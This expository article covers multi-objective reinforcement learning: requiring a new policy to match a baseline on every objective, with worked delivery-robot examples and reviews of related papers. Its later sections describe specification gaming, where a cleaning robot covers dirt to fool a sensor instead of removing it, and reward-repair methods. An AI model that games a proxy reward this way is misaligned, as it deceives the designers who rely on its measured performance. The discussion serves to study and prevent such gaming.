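# Requiring Improvement on Several Objectives at Once in Reinforcement Learning

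## Reinforcement learning, reward functions and baseline policies

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical rewards. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns the rewards, and a learning algorithm searches for a policy, or way of choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible. Writing the reward function is often the hard part because a designer may have several goals and no agreed way to weigh them. A hospital, for example, wants its patients to survive and also wants to avoid treatments that doctors almost never give. One solution is to write a separate reward function for each goal, take the policy already in use as a baseline, and accept a new policy only if it does at least as well as the baseline under every reward function.

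### The basic terms

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) describes the standard setup, in which an agent, the program that acts, interacts with an environment. At each step the agent is in some state, a description of the current situation, and takes an action. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and a reward function assigns a number to each action in each state. If the next state depends only on the present state and action, the setup is a Markov decision process. This is a simplification, since a real agent often observes only part of its situation.

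The return of a policy is the total reward the agent can expect to collect by following it. Most work discounts later rewards, multiplying each by a fixed factor slightly below one for every step of delay. With a factor of 0.99, a reward a hundred steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one. When there are several reward functions, each has its own return. The return on the k-th reward function is written J_k, and each J_k is one objective. A cost, which the designer wants to keep small, is a reward with its sign reversed.

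The value of a state is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards under a given policy. The advantage of an action in a state is how much the expected return changes if the agent takes that action once and then follows the baseline policy, rather than following the baseline throughout. A positive advantage means that the action is better than the baseline's average behaviour in that state. Each objective has its own advantages, so the same action can have a positive advantage on one objective and a negative one on another.

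In an invented example, a delivery robot can take a fast, medium or slow route, and each route has a score for delivery value and a score for harm, such as hitting pedestrians or scraping cars. The fast route scores (10, 4), the medium route (6, 1) and the slow route (0, 0). The robot's current policy, the baseline, takes the fast and slow routes half the time each, so it scores (5, 2) on average. A route's advantage is measured against that average, and a positive advantage on harm means less harm. The fast route has an advantage of +5 on delivery and −2 on harm, and the slow route has −5 and +2. The medium route, which the baseline never takes, has +1 on both.

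### Why one reward function is hard to write

Most reinforcement learning algorithms maximise a single number, so a designer with two objectives has to combine them. The usual method is a weighted sum, also called linear scalarization, which multiplies each objective by a weight λ and adds the results. The robot would then maximise delivery value minus a weight times harm, and the weight would determine which route it takes.

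| Policy | Delivery value | Harm | Sum with harm weight 1 | Sum with harm weight 2 | Sum with harm weight 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 10 | 4 | **6** | 2 | −18 |
| Medium | 6 | 1 | 5 | **4** | −1 |
| Slow | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| Baseline | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 | −9 |

If the designer guesses 1, the new robot does twice as much harm as the old one, and if the designer guesses 7, it delivers nothing of value. In both cases the learner found the best policy for the number the designer guessed, so neither result is a malfunction.

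With three routes, the designer could draw up the table and choose from it. In a realistic task, nobody can list the policies beforehand, and the designer has to train with a weight to find out what it does. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, describe the resulting routine for an engineer in industry, who decides what behaviour is wanted, writes a reward function that should produce it, trains an agent, looks at what the agent does, and repeats the process. Each round requires a full training run. A bad result may be due to the reward function or to the training, since current deep learning methods do not reliably find the optimal policy even when the reward function is correct.

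The same group measured how quickly this becomes unmanageable as requirements are added. Their agent had to reach a goal in a simulated arena while looking at a marker 90% of the time, staying off forbidden terrain 99% of the time and avoiding running out of energy 99% of the time. They subtracted a penalty from the reward for each lapse, tried seven sizes for each penalty, from a tenth to ten times the scale of the main reward, and trained one agent for every combination. With only the marker requirement, all seven agents met it and many also navigated well. Adding the terrain requirement, which interferes much more with the task, gave 49 combinations, of which two produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. None of the 343 combinations for all three requirements succeeded. The agent's behaviour didn't change when penalties were too small, and it couldn't finish the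 task when they were too large.

Seven values per weight is a coarse grid, and with one training run per setting, some of the failures may be due to chance. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that expert knowledge or a better search method would help. But each new requirement multiplies the number of combinations by seven, and in this experiment the share of good ones also fell. A somewhat finer search therefore seems unlikely to make the method practical for a designer with five or ten requirements.

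A badly chosen weight can also reward behaviour the designer did not want. In an experiment in *A Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework* (2018), an agent received one penalty for each time step and separate penalties for accelerating backwards and forwards. Three of the six weightings gave the time penalty no weight, so the agent could learn to do nothing for ever and avoid the acceleration penalties. Few designers would choose such extreme weights on purpose, but in general a learner gives up performance on objectives with low weights to gain on those with higher weights.

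*A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) warns that the relation between a weight and the outcome may well be non-linear. Doubling the reward for a power plant's output, for example, need not make output twice as important in the final policy. In the robot example, raising the harm weight from 2 to 3 changes nothing (medium still wins, with 3 against −2 for fast), but lowering it from 2 to 1 quadruples the harm. Sometimes the right weight is also unknown until the policy goes into use. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) discusses such cases, where the weight is a future price, such as the price of pollution.

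Many researchers hold the reward hypothesis, the view that a single reward function is enough to express any task. This is an objection to using several objectives, because if the hypothesis is true, the right single reward exists and the designer only has to find it. Roy and colleagues answer that the hypothesis doesn't guarantee that this reward function is simple or that a person could think of it. That seems right in practice. But the objection does apply to a designer who writes several reward functions and adds them up with fixed weights. As *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) points out, this gains nothing over writing a single reward function, because the weighted sum is itself one. (This assumes that all the reward functions share a discount factor.) Separate objectives can help only if the method uses them individually, not just through their sum.

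### Comparing policies without a weight

Some policies can be compared without weighting the objectives. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The medium route, at (6, 1), dominates the baseline, at (5, 2), because it delivers more and harms less. Anyone who likes deliveries and dislikes harm will prefer it, however strongly they feel about either. None of the three routes dominates another, because each step from slow to medium to fast increases both deliveries and harm. Policies that no other policy dominates form the Pareto frontier, and choosing among them requires some judgement about trade-offs.

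Comparing the new policy with the baseline on each objective separately matters. Satija, Pineau and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Objective SPIBB*, consider requiring only that the new policy beat the baseline on the weighted sum, but reject this because a large gain on one objective can hide a loss on another. In the table, for example, the fast route beats the baseline by 6 to 3 with a harm weight of 1, even though it doubles the harm.

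A constrained Markov decision process also keeps objectives separate. The designer picks one return to maximise, called the primary objective, and sets a limit on each of the others. For the robot, this could mean maximising delivery value while keeping average harm at or below 2. The medium route's harm is below this limit, so the robot can sometimes take the fast route and still meet it. Taking the medium route on two-thirds of trips and the fast route on the rest gives an average harm of exactly 2 and an average delivery value of about 7.3, which is higher than any single route achieves within the limit.

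So the best policy under a limit may have to randomise, which is never necessary with one return and no limits. Little randomising is needed. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves, for a broad class of such problems, that if at least one policy meets all the limits, then some optimal policy uses at most one more action per limit, in total across all states, than a policy that never randomises. The robot has one limit and mixes in one extra route.

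A limit is easier to explain to a colleague than a weight because it is in the units of what it limits, such as harm per trip. But someone still has to choose it. A harm limit of 0 would leave the robot only the slow route, and a limit of 4 would rule out nothing. Satija and colleagues regard the need to know the thresholds in advance as the major limitation of the framework. Roy and colleagues mention one set of experiments in which the researchers had to train an agent without limits to see what range of costs was typical before they could choose sensible ones.

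A baseline policy provides such numbers without extra work. The old robot delivers 5 and harms 2, and its operator has tolerated this. We can require a new policy to do no worse on either score without deciding how much harm a delivery is worth, but this assumes that the old robot's record is an acceptable minimum standard.

### Where the idea comes from

The work on limits is the oldest. The standard reference is Eitan Altman's 1999 book on constrained Markov decision processes, but *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* (1996) had already maximised one discounted reward under limits on several others. In this literature the limits are fixed numbers that don't depend on any existing policy.

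The baseline arose from a different concern, that a newly learned policy might be worse than the one it replaces. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015) worked with a single reward and records of past behaviour. The user sets a lowest acceptable return, such as the current policy's, and a failure probability δ, the largest acceptable chance that the algorithm returns a policy below that level. If the records do not support any policy with enough confidence, the algorithm returns "no solution found". They report that this caution requires heavy computation and more data than ordinary methods need before any improvement appears.

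Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, built the baseline policy into the learning algorithm. Where the records contain too few examples of an action in some state, the new policy copies the baseline's probability for that action. They had in mind systems that run on many devices and are slow to patch, and fields like crop management, where the result of a bad decision may take years to show. Their guarantee adds an allowance ζ, the largest loss relative to the baseline that the user will tolerate. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still states the problem in terms of a baseline, an allowance and a confidence level.

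Satija and colleagues extended this work from one reward to several, requiring the new policy to do at least as well as the baseline on each while maximising a weighted sum that the user chooses. Their algorithm has to check each reward explicitly, because the policy that maximises the sum may have a lower estimated return than the baseline on one of them. A learner that maximises the estimated return of a single reward doesn't need this check, because the baseline is always among the candidates and the learner will never pick a policy that looks worse.

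A version of the same requirement has since appeared in the technology industry, where it applies to "guardrail" outcomes. *SNPL* (Cho, Pop and colleagues, 2025) maximises a "goal" outcome, such as how many users stay with a service, while guardrail outcomes, such as the cost of sending text messages, must not get worse than under the status quo by more than a stated proportion. The setting is simpler because decisions do not affect later situations. *SNPL* describes earlier work on safe policy learning as dealing with a single outcome. That is true of the work by Thomas and Laroche and their colleagues, but Satija and colleagues had already required improvement on several rewards in problems where one decision leads to the next.

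## Why improving on every objective makes exact weights less necessary

If a new policy does at least as well as the baseline on every objective, it also does at least as well on every weighted sum of them, as long as no weight is negative. So a designer who doesn't know the right weights can still know that the new policy is no worse than the baseline.

### The formal requirement

Satija and colleagues express the requirement as a probability, since a learner with a finite set of records can only estimate a policy's returns. A policy π qualifies only if, given the records,

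P( J_k(π) − J_k(π_b) > −ζ for every objective k ) > 1 − δ

where π_b is the baseline policy, ζ is the allowance and δ is the failure probability. With ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the learner must be more than 95% sure that no objective falls by 0.1 or more. That figure covers all the objectives together. If a policy has a 4% chance of failing on one objective and an independent 4% chance of failing on another, its total chance of failure is nearly 8%, and it does not qualify.

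The method looks for the qualifying policy with the largest weighted sum λ_1 J_1 + … + λ_d J_d, where the user chooses the positive weights. A bad choice of weights can no longer lead to a policy that gains on one objective through a large loss on another. Satija and colleagues expect users to make mistakes in choosing weights, and want them to be able to try reward designs "without worrying about the risks of ill-defined scalarizations".

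### Why the weights drop out

Suppose for the moment that the designer knows every return exactly and sets the allowance to zero. Let Δ_k be the new policy's gain over the baseline on objective k, so that a negative Δ_k is a loss. The new policy's weighted sum then exceeds the baseline's by

λ_1 Δ_1 + λ_2 Δ_2 + … + λ_d Δ_d.

If every gain and every weight is non-negative, the weighted sum of the gains is non-negative too. But if the policy loses on one objective, say Δ_1 < 0, someone who gives that objective a weight of 1 and the others a weight of 0 will prefer the baseline. Requiring every weight to be positive doesn't change this, because the other weights can still be too small to make up for the loss. A policy is therefore at least as good as the baseline under all non-negative weights exactly when it is no worse on any objective.

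If the allowance ζ is positive, a policy that meets the requirement can be slightly worse on the weighted sum, but by less than ζ times the total of the weights.

In the delivery robot example, the medium route gains 1 on deliveries and 1 on harm. With a weight λ_v on delivery value and λ_h on harm, it beats the baseline by λ_v + λ_h, which is positive for any positive weights. The fast route gains 5 on deliveries and loses 2 on harm, so it beats the baseline only if 5λ_v > 2λ_h, meaning the harm weight is less than 2.5 times the delivery weight. The slow route beats the baseline only if the harm weight is more than 2.5 times the delivery weight. A designer who thinks harm matters two or three times as much as delivery, but can't say which, can still tell that the medium route is an improvement, but can't tell whether the fast route is.

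The requirement also limits the damage from a bad guess at the weights. The table below gives the best policy with and without the requirement for each of the three harm weights in the earlier table. The delivery weight is 1, and the robot may mix routes.

| Harm weight | Best policy without the requirement | Delivery value, harm | Best policy with the requirement | Delivery value, harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
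| 1 | Fast | 10, 4 | Medium on 2/3 of trips, fast on 1/3 | 7.3, 2 |
| 2 | Medium | 6, 1 | Medium | 6, 1 |
| 7 | Slow | 0, 0 | Medium on 5/6 of trips, slow on 1/6 | 5, 0.8 |

With the requirement, a wrong guess about the harm weight still changes the policy, but the result is always at least as good as the baseline's (5, 2) on both objectives. However, the requirement can slightly lower the score when the guess is right. If the harm weight really is 1, the fast route scores 6, while the best policy that meets the requirement scores about 5.3.

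The new policy also scores at least as high as the baseline under any scoring rule in which raising one return never lowers the score, even if the rule doesn't add the objectives up. For example, each extra delivery could count for less than the one before.

### Units and allowances

When the allowance is zero, the choice of units doesn't matter either. Recording harm in cents instead of dollars multiplies the harm of both policies by 100, so the policy that did more harm still does. In a weighted sum, the same change makes harm count 100 times as much unless the designer also divides its weight by 100.

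With a positive allowance, the choice of units matters again. Satija and colleagues use one ζ for all objectives, so an allowance of 1 permits almost a dollar of extra harm if the records are in dollars and almost a cent if they are in cents. Cho and colleagues avoid this by stating each guardrail outcome's tolerance as a separate proportion of its baseline value. This works less well when the baseline value is close to zero, because even a large proportion of it then permits almost no loss. Cho and colleagues also let the user list the goal outcome, which the algorithm is trying to raise, as a guardrail with a tolerance of zero. This guarantees with high probability that the goal outcome does not fall.

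### Why it is not enough to protect the weighted sum

A single requirement on the weighted sum would be simpler, but it would let a gain on one objective offset a loss on another. Satija and colleagues give the algebra in an appendix. With two objectives and no allowance, the requirement is only that λ_1 Δ_1 + λ_2 Δ_2 be at least zero. A policy can meet it with any loss on the second objective if its gain on the first is at least λ_2/λ_1 times as large. With equal weights, the fast route would still pass if its harm were 7 instead of 4.

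The simpler requirement protects against errors in the estimated returns but not against errors in the weights, which more data can't correct. In gridworld experiments by Satija and colleagues, a learner that maximised only the weighted sum often did worse than the baseline on some objective, however much data it had.

### Learning from an expert whose priorities are unknown

The idea of protecting against every possible set of weights predates the work on baselines. Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, applied it to programs that learn a task by watching an expert. They assume that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed and collisions, with weights the program doesn't know. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng had earlier proposed matching the expert's average total on each feature. Equal totals give equal rewards under any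 weights, so the program performs about as well as the expert, and therefore poorly if the expert does.

Syed and Schapire assume one more thing, that the designer knows the sign of each weight, meaning whether more of a feature is good or bad. Reversing the bad features makes all the weights non-negative. They then treat learning as a game. The program picks a policy, and an opponent picks the weights, which must add up to one, that make this policy look worst compared with the expert. The program's aim is to make the result as large as possible:

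max over policies of the min over weights of λ_1 Δ_1 + … + λ_d Δ_d

where Δ_k is now the gain over the expert on feature k.

The opponent does best by putting all the weight on the feature with the smallest gain, so the program maximises its smallest gain. The resulting smallest gain can't be below zero, because the program could always match the expert. If it is above zero, the program beats the expert on every feature and therefore under every set of weights.

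For the robot, with the baseline as the expert, the solution is the medium route, which gains 1 on each objective. Mixing in the fast route would reduce the gain on harm, and mixing in the slow route would reduce the gain on deliveries. Unlike the non-degradation requirement, this rule picks out a policy, but the choice depends on the units. If the designer records harm in units a tenth of the size, the medium route's gain on harm becomes 10, and the solution changes to taking the fast route on about a quarter of trips, which reduces the gain on harm but increases deliveries.

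Their algorithm starts with equal weights and finds the best policy for them, which is an ordinary problem with one reward. It then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy did worst relative to the expert, and repeats. The final policy is to pick one of the policies found along the way at random and follow it throughout. The number of rounds needed grows only logarithmically with the number of features.

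Syed and Schapire tested the algorithm in a simulator of a three-lane highway, with features for speed, collisions and leaving the road. One expert drove at top speed, ignored other cars and had 1.1 collisions per second. Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both the speed and the collisions, while the new algorithm kept the speed and had 0.5 collisions per second. Another expert drove slowly and tried to hit cars and leave the road. The new algorithm learned from this expert to drive at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. It learned the same behaviour with no expert at all, so the improvement evidently came from the signs of the features rather than the demonstrations. This is a toy problem with three features whose signs nobody would dispute.

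### Comparing with individual demonstrations

An expert's average combines good attempts and bad ones, so a program can beat the average and still do worse than the expert's better attempts. Ziebart, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Uniformly Superhuman Autonomy via Subdominance Minimization*, compare the program with each human demonstration separately. Their measure, subdominance, is how far the program is from being at least as good as a demonstration on every cost. For one cost it is

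max( 0, α_k × (program's cost − demonstration's cost) + β_k )

and one version of the measure adds this up over all the costs. The margin β_k makes the program win by a clear amount, and the slope α_k determines how quickly the penalty grows.

Suppose a demonstration took 10 seconds and contained 4 errors, and the program takes 12 seconds and makes 1 error. With slopes of 1 and no margin, the subdominance is 2 for the extra time plus 0 for the errors. In an equally weighted sum, the three fewer errors would outweigh the two extra seconds, but they don't reduce the subdominance. With a margin of 1, the subdominance rises to 3.

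Ziebart and colleagues prove that, without a margin, the total subdominance is the most that the program's weighted cost can exceed the demonstration's when each weight is between 0 and α_k. The worst weights are α_k wherever the program does worse and 0 wherever it does better, much like the opponent's choice in Syed and Schapire's game. If the subdominance is zero, the program is at least as good as the demonstration under any non-negative weights, so it doesn't matter whether demonstrators had different priorities.

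They tested this with recordings of 20 people who each moved a computer cursor to a target 300 times. The costs were based on the cursor's distance from the target, its speed and its acceleration. A program trained to minimise subdominance was at least as good on every cost as 78% of the demonstrations kept back for testing. A standard method that infers one cost function from all the demonstrations did so for 50%, and for at most 72% after the researchers removed slow demonstrations from its training data.

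In *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025) use subdominance as the penalty in reinforcement learning, so the program improves its policy directly without estimating the weights. They start from Herbert Simon's theory of satisficing, that people facing hard decisions settle for something acceptable instead of looking for the best. A demonstrator's standard might be an unstated limit on total cost. Their demonstration stayed within that limit, so a program that does no worse on any cost will too.

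The experiments used programs trained on five simulated control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and moving three simple robots forward. Each task had 100 demonstrations by a deliberately imperfect policy. The acceptability score was how often the program was at least as good as an unseen demonstration on every cost, divided by how often a randomly chosen demonstration was. A score of 1 is therefore no better than picking a demonstration at random. The experiments also measured the return on each task's own reward, which the new method does not use in training, and repeated the landing task with human demonstrations.

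The table shows the version of the method that learns by trial and error from whole runs. Each column compares it with the best of five other imitation methods on that task, so the comparison method varies.

| Task | Acceptability: subdominance | Acceptability: best rival | Return: demonstrations | Return: subdominance | Return: best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pole on a cart | 2.64 | 2.24 | 116 | 198 | 200 |
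| Lunar lander | 1.03 | 0.02 | 113 | 268 | 256 |
| Hopper | 1.63 | 6.40 | 858 | 1,470 | 2,657 |
| Half-cheetah | 1.93 | 3.99 | 686 | 1,591 | 1,595 |
| Walker | 1.44 | 8.73 | 891 | 1,688 | 526 |
| Lunar lander, human demonstrations | – | – | 173 | 193 | −75 |

The method's main strength is consistency. No rival matches its acceptability of above 1 on all five tasks, and its return is higher than the demonstrations' average on every task. But on three of the tasks, at least one rival has a higher acceptability, and the method's 1.03 on the lunar lander is barely better than chance. The result with human demonstrations is also fragile. Shah and colleagues tried four other versions of their method on the same data, and all four did much worse than the people, with returns between 6 and −487.

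### Where the argument stops

The proof covers every weighting of the objectives on the designer's list, but no objectives outside it. Shah and colleagues give an example in which the only objective is to minimize a penalty of 10 for every step that does not end in success. A demonstration that succeeds after four such steps has a total penalty of 40, and a slower success has 60. A program that fails after three steps has only 30, so it scores better than the successful demonstration. They saw programs learn to end runs early for this reason, and dealt with it by adding a fixed penalty for the missing steps.

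The researchers' main experiments include a less artificial case, in which one version of their method learned its own cost features instead of using the ones they had listed. On the lunar lander, this version had the highest acceptability of all the methods on the listed costs, 2.24, but it landed badly, with an average return of −269 compared with 113 for the demonstrations. A policy can also do well on the listed rewards but badly at the task when one of those rewards is only a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designer wants.

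The designer also has to get the sign of each feature right. If the designer lists speed as a benefit and the robot works in a street where speed is dangerous, the requirement rules out slowing down, even though that would be safer. Syed and Schapire suggest that a designer who is unsure of a feature's sign should include both the feature and its negative. This is safe, but any change in the feature is then a loss on one of the two, so the program has to match the expert on it exactly. If the designer does this for every feature, the program can imitate the expert but not improve on it.

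Averaging returns over many runs can cause a different problem when utility is not a weighted sum of the objectives. Weighted sums are unaffected because the average of a weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the averages. *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) gives the example of a patient weighing a cure against side effects, who cares about their own outcome, not the average patient's. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* describes a policy whose average return is one and a half times another's on both objectives, but whose utility is zero in every run.

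A policy can improve the average on every objective and still leave some users worse off. For example, a new policy might deliver (3, 0) half the time and (0, 3) the other half, while the old one always delivers (1, 1). The averages are (1.5, 1.5) and (1, 1), so the new policy easily meets the non-degradation requirement. But a user who needs some of both, and whose satisfaction is the product of the two numbers, always gets 0 from the new policy and 1 from the old one. For such users, Hayes and Verstraeten (2021), in *Expected Scalarised Returns Dominance*, propose comparing the whole distribution of outcomes using first-order stochastic dominance. For a single quantity, this means the new policy is at least as likely as the old one to reach any given level, which is a stricter condition than a higher average.

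Finally, the requirement rules out policies that do worse on any objective, but it doesn't determine which of the remaining policies to use. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines a safe Pareto optimal policy as a safe policy that no other safe policy dominates, and there are usually many of these. The three policies in the robot table that meet the requirement are all safe Pareto optimal. To choose between 7.3 deliveries with a harm of 2 and 5 deliveries with a harm of 0.8, the designer has to judge how much harm a delivery is worth, which they couldn't do to begin with. The weights also made a large difference to the result when Satija and colleagues applied their method to hospital records.

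The room for improvement depends on the baseline and the number of objectives. If the old robot had always taken the medium route, no policy could have improved one objective without worsening the other, so a requirement with zero allowance would have permitted no change. Each added objective also gives a policy another way to fail the requirement. In their gridworld, Satija and colleagues found that their methods continued to improve on the baseline with up to 17 objectives. Beyond that, the methods became very conservative and tended to do no better than return the baseline.

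## Choosing the reward functions and the baseline

How much the non-degradation requirement is worth depends on which objectives the designer lists and which baseline they pick.

### Choosing the reward functions

A first list of objectives usually mixes goals with ways of reaching them. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, suggest asking why each item matters, and repeating the question until the answer is something that matters for its own sake. For a self-driving car, avoiding traffic and construction saves time, while avoiding tolls and choosing fuel-efficient routes saves money. Driving safely and smoothly matters because it reduces collisions and keeps passengers comfortable.

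This matters more for a requirement than for a weighted sum. If the designer lists "avoid construction" as an objective, the new policy can't pass more building sites than the baseline does, even when that would save time and make nothing else worse. Shaping, which gives extra reward for behaviour the designer expects to help, causes the same problem. *Objective-Behavior Alignment* (2026) mentions unsafe shaping among the flaws that earlier research found in most published reward functions. A designer can still use shaping to speed up training, but shouldn't require the new policy to match the baseline on it.

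Each concern needs its own reward, because a reward that combines two concerns implicitly weights one against the other. The delivery robot's harm score, for example, covers both hitting pedestrians and scraping cars. A policy that hits one more pedestrian and scrapes several fewer cars could have the same score as the old policy and meet the requirement. A designer who wouldn't accept that trade-off has to score the two separately.

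The designer also has to know whether each quantity should be higher or lower, since the argument for ignoring the weights assumes that no weight is negative. Some quantities, such as blood sugar, are best in the middle of their range, so the designer can instead use the distance from the healthy range, which should always be small.

Many goals can't be measured directly, so the designer needs a proxy. For the car, Shi and Knox propose trip duration, trip cost, peak acceleration (for collisions) and a passenger satisfaction score (for discomfort). If no proxy exists, they advise splitting the goal into more concrete ones. If the proxy can't be observed during training, they advise using something that causes it, which might be the harshness of the braking for passenger satisfaction. A designer who learns from records can only use what they contain or what can be computed from them. Satija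 and colleagues computed one of their hospital rewards by counting how often doctors had given each treatment. The designer also needs to check each proxy for cases it might miss. Peak acceleration would register a crash into a wall, but perhaps not a slow collision with a pedestrian.

Finally, the list of objectives should be short, because each extra objective makes it harder to show that a policy meets all the requirements. In Shi and Knox's procedure for shortening it, the designer draws a diagram of which quantities cause which and gives each quantity a penalty, such as the difficulty of measuring it. A quantity counts as covered if it is on the list or all its direct causes are covered. A standard network algorithm then finds the list with the lowest total penalty that covers everything the designer cares about.

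This procedure needs care when each item on the list becomes a requirement. Suppose speed is the only direct cause of both trip time and collisions in the diagram. Speed alone then covers both, but going faster shortens trips and increases collisions, so neither a higher nor a lower speed is better overall. The designer would have to keep trip time and collisions as separate objectives. Shi and Knox prove that their algorithm finds the lowest-cost list, but they don't test the framework on a task.

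### Choosing the baseline

If the minimum for every objective comes from the same baseline policy, at least one policy can meet them all, because the baseline itself does. If the minimums come from different policies, it may be impossible to meet them all. For example, no robot can deliver as much as on the fast route (10) while doing as little harm as on the slow route (0).

When the designer has only records, the baseline is usually the policy that produced them, because averaging the recorded rewards gives its returns directly. Algorithms like that of Laroche and colleagues also fall back on this policy where there are few records.

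Often nobody has written the baseline policy down, because it consists of the habits of many doctors or drivers, so the designer has to estimate it. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* estimates it by counting actions in the records. If a state appears 20 times and is followed by a certain action 15 times, the estimated baseline takes that action 75% of the time. In states that never appear, the estimate makes all actions equally likely. This is only a placeholder, since doctors don't choose treatments at random. Satija and colleagues assume that all the records come from one policy, and leave records from several policies of differing quality to future work. An estimate from many doctors' records blends their habits, so a policy can match it and still do worse than the best doctor.

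**The system now in use** is the natural baseline when the question is whether to replace it. Cho and colleagues allow this system to differ from the policy that produced the data, provided the data come from an experiment that gave every option at least some minimum chance of being chosen for every kind of user. Suppose the experiment sent text messages to a random half of users, while the current system sends them to everyone. The company can estimate the current system's results by counting each user who got a message twice and leaving out the rest. The disadvantage is that the baseline's returns are also uncertain, especially if the experiment rarely chose the options that the current system uses.

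**A hand-written controller** needs no past data, and the designer can inspect it and run it in a simulator as often as necessary. But if nobody has ever relied on the controller, there may be little reason to treat its performance as an acceptable minimum.

**Human demonstrations** are a useful baseline when no program can do the task yet, but Shah and colleagues warn against assuming they are close to optimal. A novice who lands a simulated spacecraft without crashing may be satisfied even if the landing was slow and jerky, and people's standards can change with experience, tiredness or the weather. Programs also react faster and move more precisely than people, so a human baseline may be too low.

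Whichever baseline the designer picks, the new policy is allowed to do as badly as the baseline on any objective. A learner that maximises something else will often do no better than that. With a harm weight of 1, for example, the best qualifying policy for the delivery robot causes exactly as much harm as the old robot did. If the baseline were the reckless driver in Syed and Schapire's experiment, a policy that crashed just as often would meet the requirement, but calling it safe would be misleading.

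A baseline that does very well on one objective causes the opposite problem, because it leaves little room to improve the others. In either case, the designer can replace the baseline's score on that objective with a fixed limit.

### When a listed reward is only a proxy

A good baseline doesn't help if a policy can raise a listed reward without doing what the reward stands for. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the term "specification gaming" for behaviour that meets the literal objective but not the intended one. Their example is a student who copies someone else's homework to get a good mark.

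In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*, Osei (2026) built a small environment to study this. A cleaning robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four of which contain dirt and one of which contains a bin. It can vacuum up one unit of dirt at a time and carry it to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A cheap sensor counts the cells that look clean, including those with covered dirt. The highest count is 24 because the bin's cell is excluded. The true objective is the number of units delivered to the bin.

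Osei wrote two policies by hand and ran each for 40 steps on 20 random layouts. One covers any dirt it finds, and the other always takes dirt to the bin.

| Hand-written policy | Final sensor score | Units delivered, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Concealing | 24.0 | 0 |
| Honest | 23.9 | 3.6 |

If the honest policy is the baseline and the sensor score is the only objective, the concealing policy meets the requirement even with no allowance, although it removes no dirt. If the concealing policy were the baseline, the honest policy would fail. More data would not change either result, because the sensor scores are accurate and the fault is in the choice of reward.

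Osei's remedy is to add a cost signal. The robot incurs a cost of 1 each time it covers dirt, and a cost of 1 if it is still carrying dirt at the end of the run. There are four things that can happen to a unit of dirt:

| What the robot does with the dirt | Rise in sensor score | True reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivers it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Covers it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks it up but doesn't deliver it | 1 | 0 | 1 |
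| Leaves it | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the rise in the sensor score equals the true reward plus the cost. The same is therefore true of the totals for a whole run:

proxy = true + cost

where "proxy" is the total rise in the sensor score. If something keeps the cost of every run at or below K, the true reward is always at least the proxy minus K.

The identity also means that the non-degradation requirement protects the true reward here, although Osei doesn't discuss this. The true reward is the proxy minus the cost, so it is a weighted sum of two listed objectives with weights of 1. A policy that does at least as well as the baseline on both must therefore deliver at least as much dirt, even if nobody measures deliveries. The concealing policy fails this requirement because its cost is 4, while the honest policy's is about 0.3. The identity is exact only without discounting, because the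 sensor score rises when the robot picks up dirt and the true reward comes later, on delivery.

This remedy works only if the designer knows every way of fooling the sensor and can detect each one. If the robot could also push dirt out of the sensor's view, the sensor score would rise without a penalty and the identity would no longer hold. Osei acknowledges that the identity depends on the structure of this environment and may not hold in others. Shi and Knox suggest using several proxies, chosen so that a policy can do well on all of them only by doing roughly what the designer wants. In this example, the designer could add a scale under the bin. Separate requirements suit this approach because a high sensor score can't make up for an empty bin.

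Osei also trained two agents, using a neural network to estimate the value of each action. One agent learned from the sensor alone, and the other also lost 2 points for each unit of cost. The guarantee involving K doesn't apply here because the penalty is a fixed weight, not an enforced limit. Both agents finished with a sensor score of 23, but the sensor-only agent covered two units of dirt and delivered none, while the penalised agent delivered two of the four units and covered none.

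The cost signal may not explain the whole difference. The penalised agent trained for 800 runs and the sensor-only agent for 500. The penalised agent also learned from 20 demonstrations of honest cleaning, which made up half of each training batch, and Osei doesn't say whether the sensor-only agent had them too. The demonstrations evidently mattered, because when new experience overwrote them in the agent's memory in an earlier version, its true reward fell back towards that of the sensor-only agent despite the penalty. Both agents trained and ran on a single layout, so the result may not carry over to others.

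Some of the reported figures are also inconsistent. Osei describes the penalised agent's final policy as free of abandoned dirt but reports a cost of 1. Since this agent covered nothing, it must still have been carrying a unit at the end. For the sensor-only agent, Osei reports a proxy total of 2, but the final score of 23 is 3 more than the 20 cells that look clean at the start.

### Repairing a reward with human preferences

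A designer who can't list the ways of gaming a reward may still recognise gaming when they see it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use such judgements to correct a faulty reward. The designer supplies a proxy reward and a reference policy, such as an earlier system or a set of simple rules. The method then repeats four steps:

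1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Run both this policy and the reference policy.
3. Ask a person to compare pairs of runs, one from each policy, and say which is better.
4. Learn a correction from all the answers so far, and add it to the original proxy reward.

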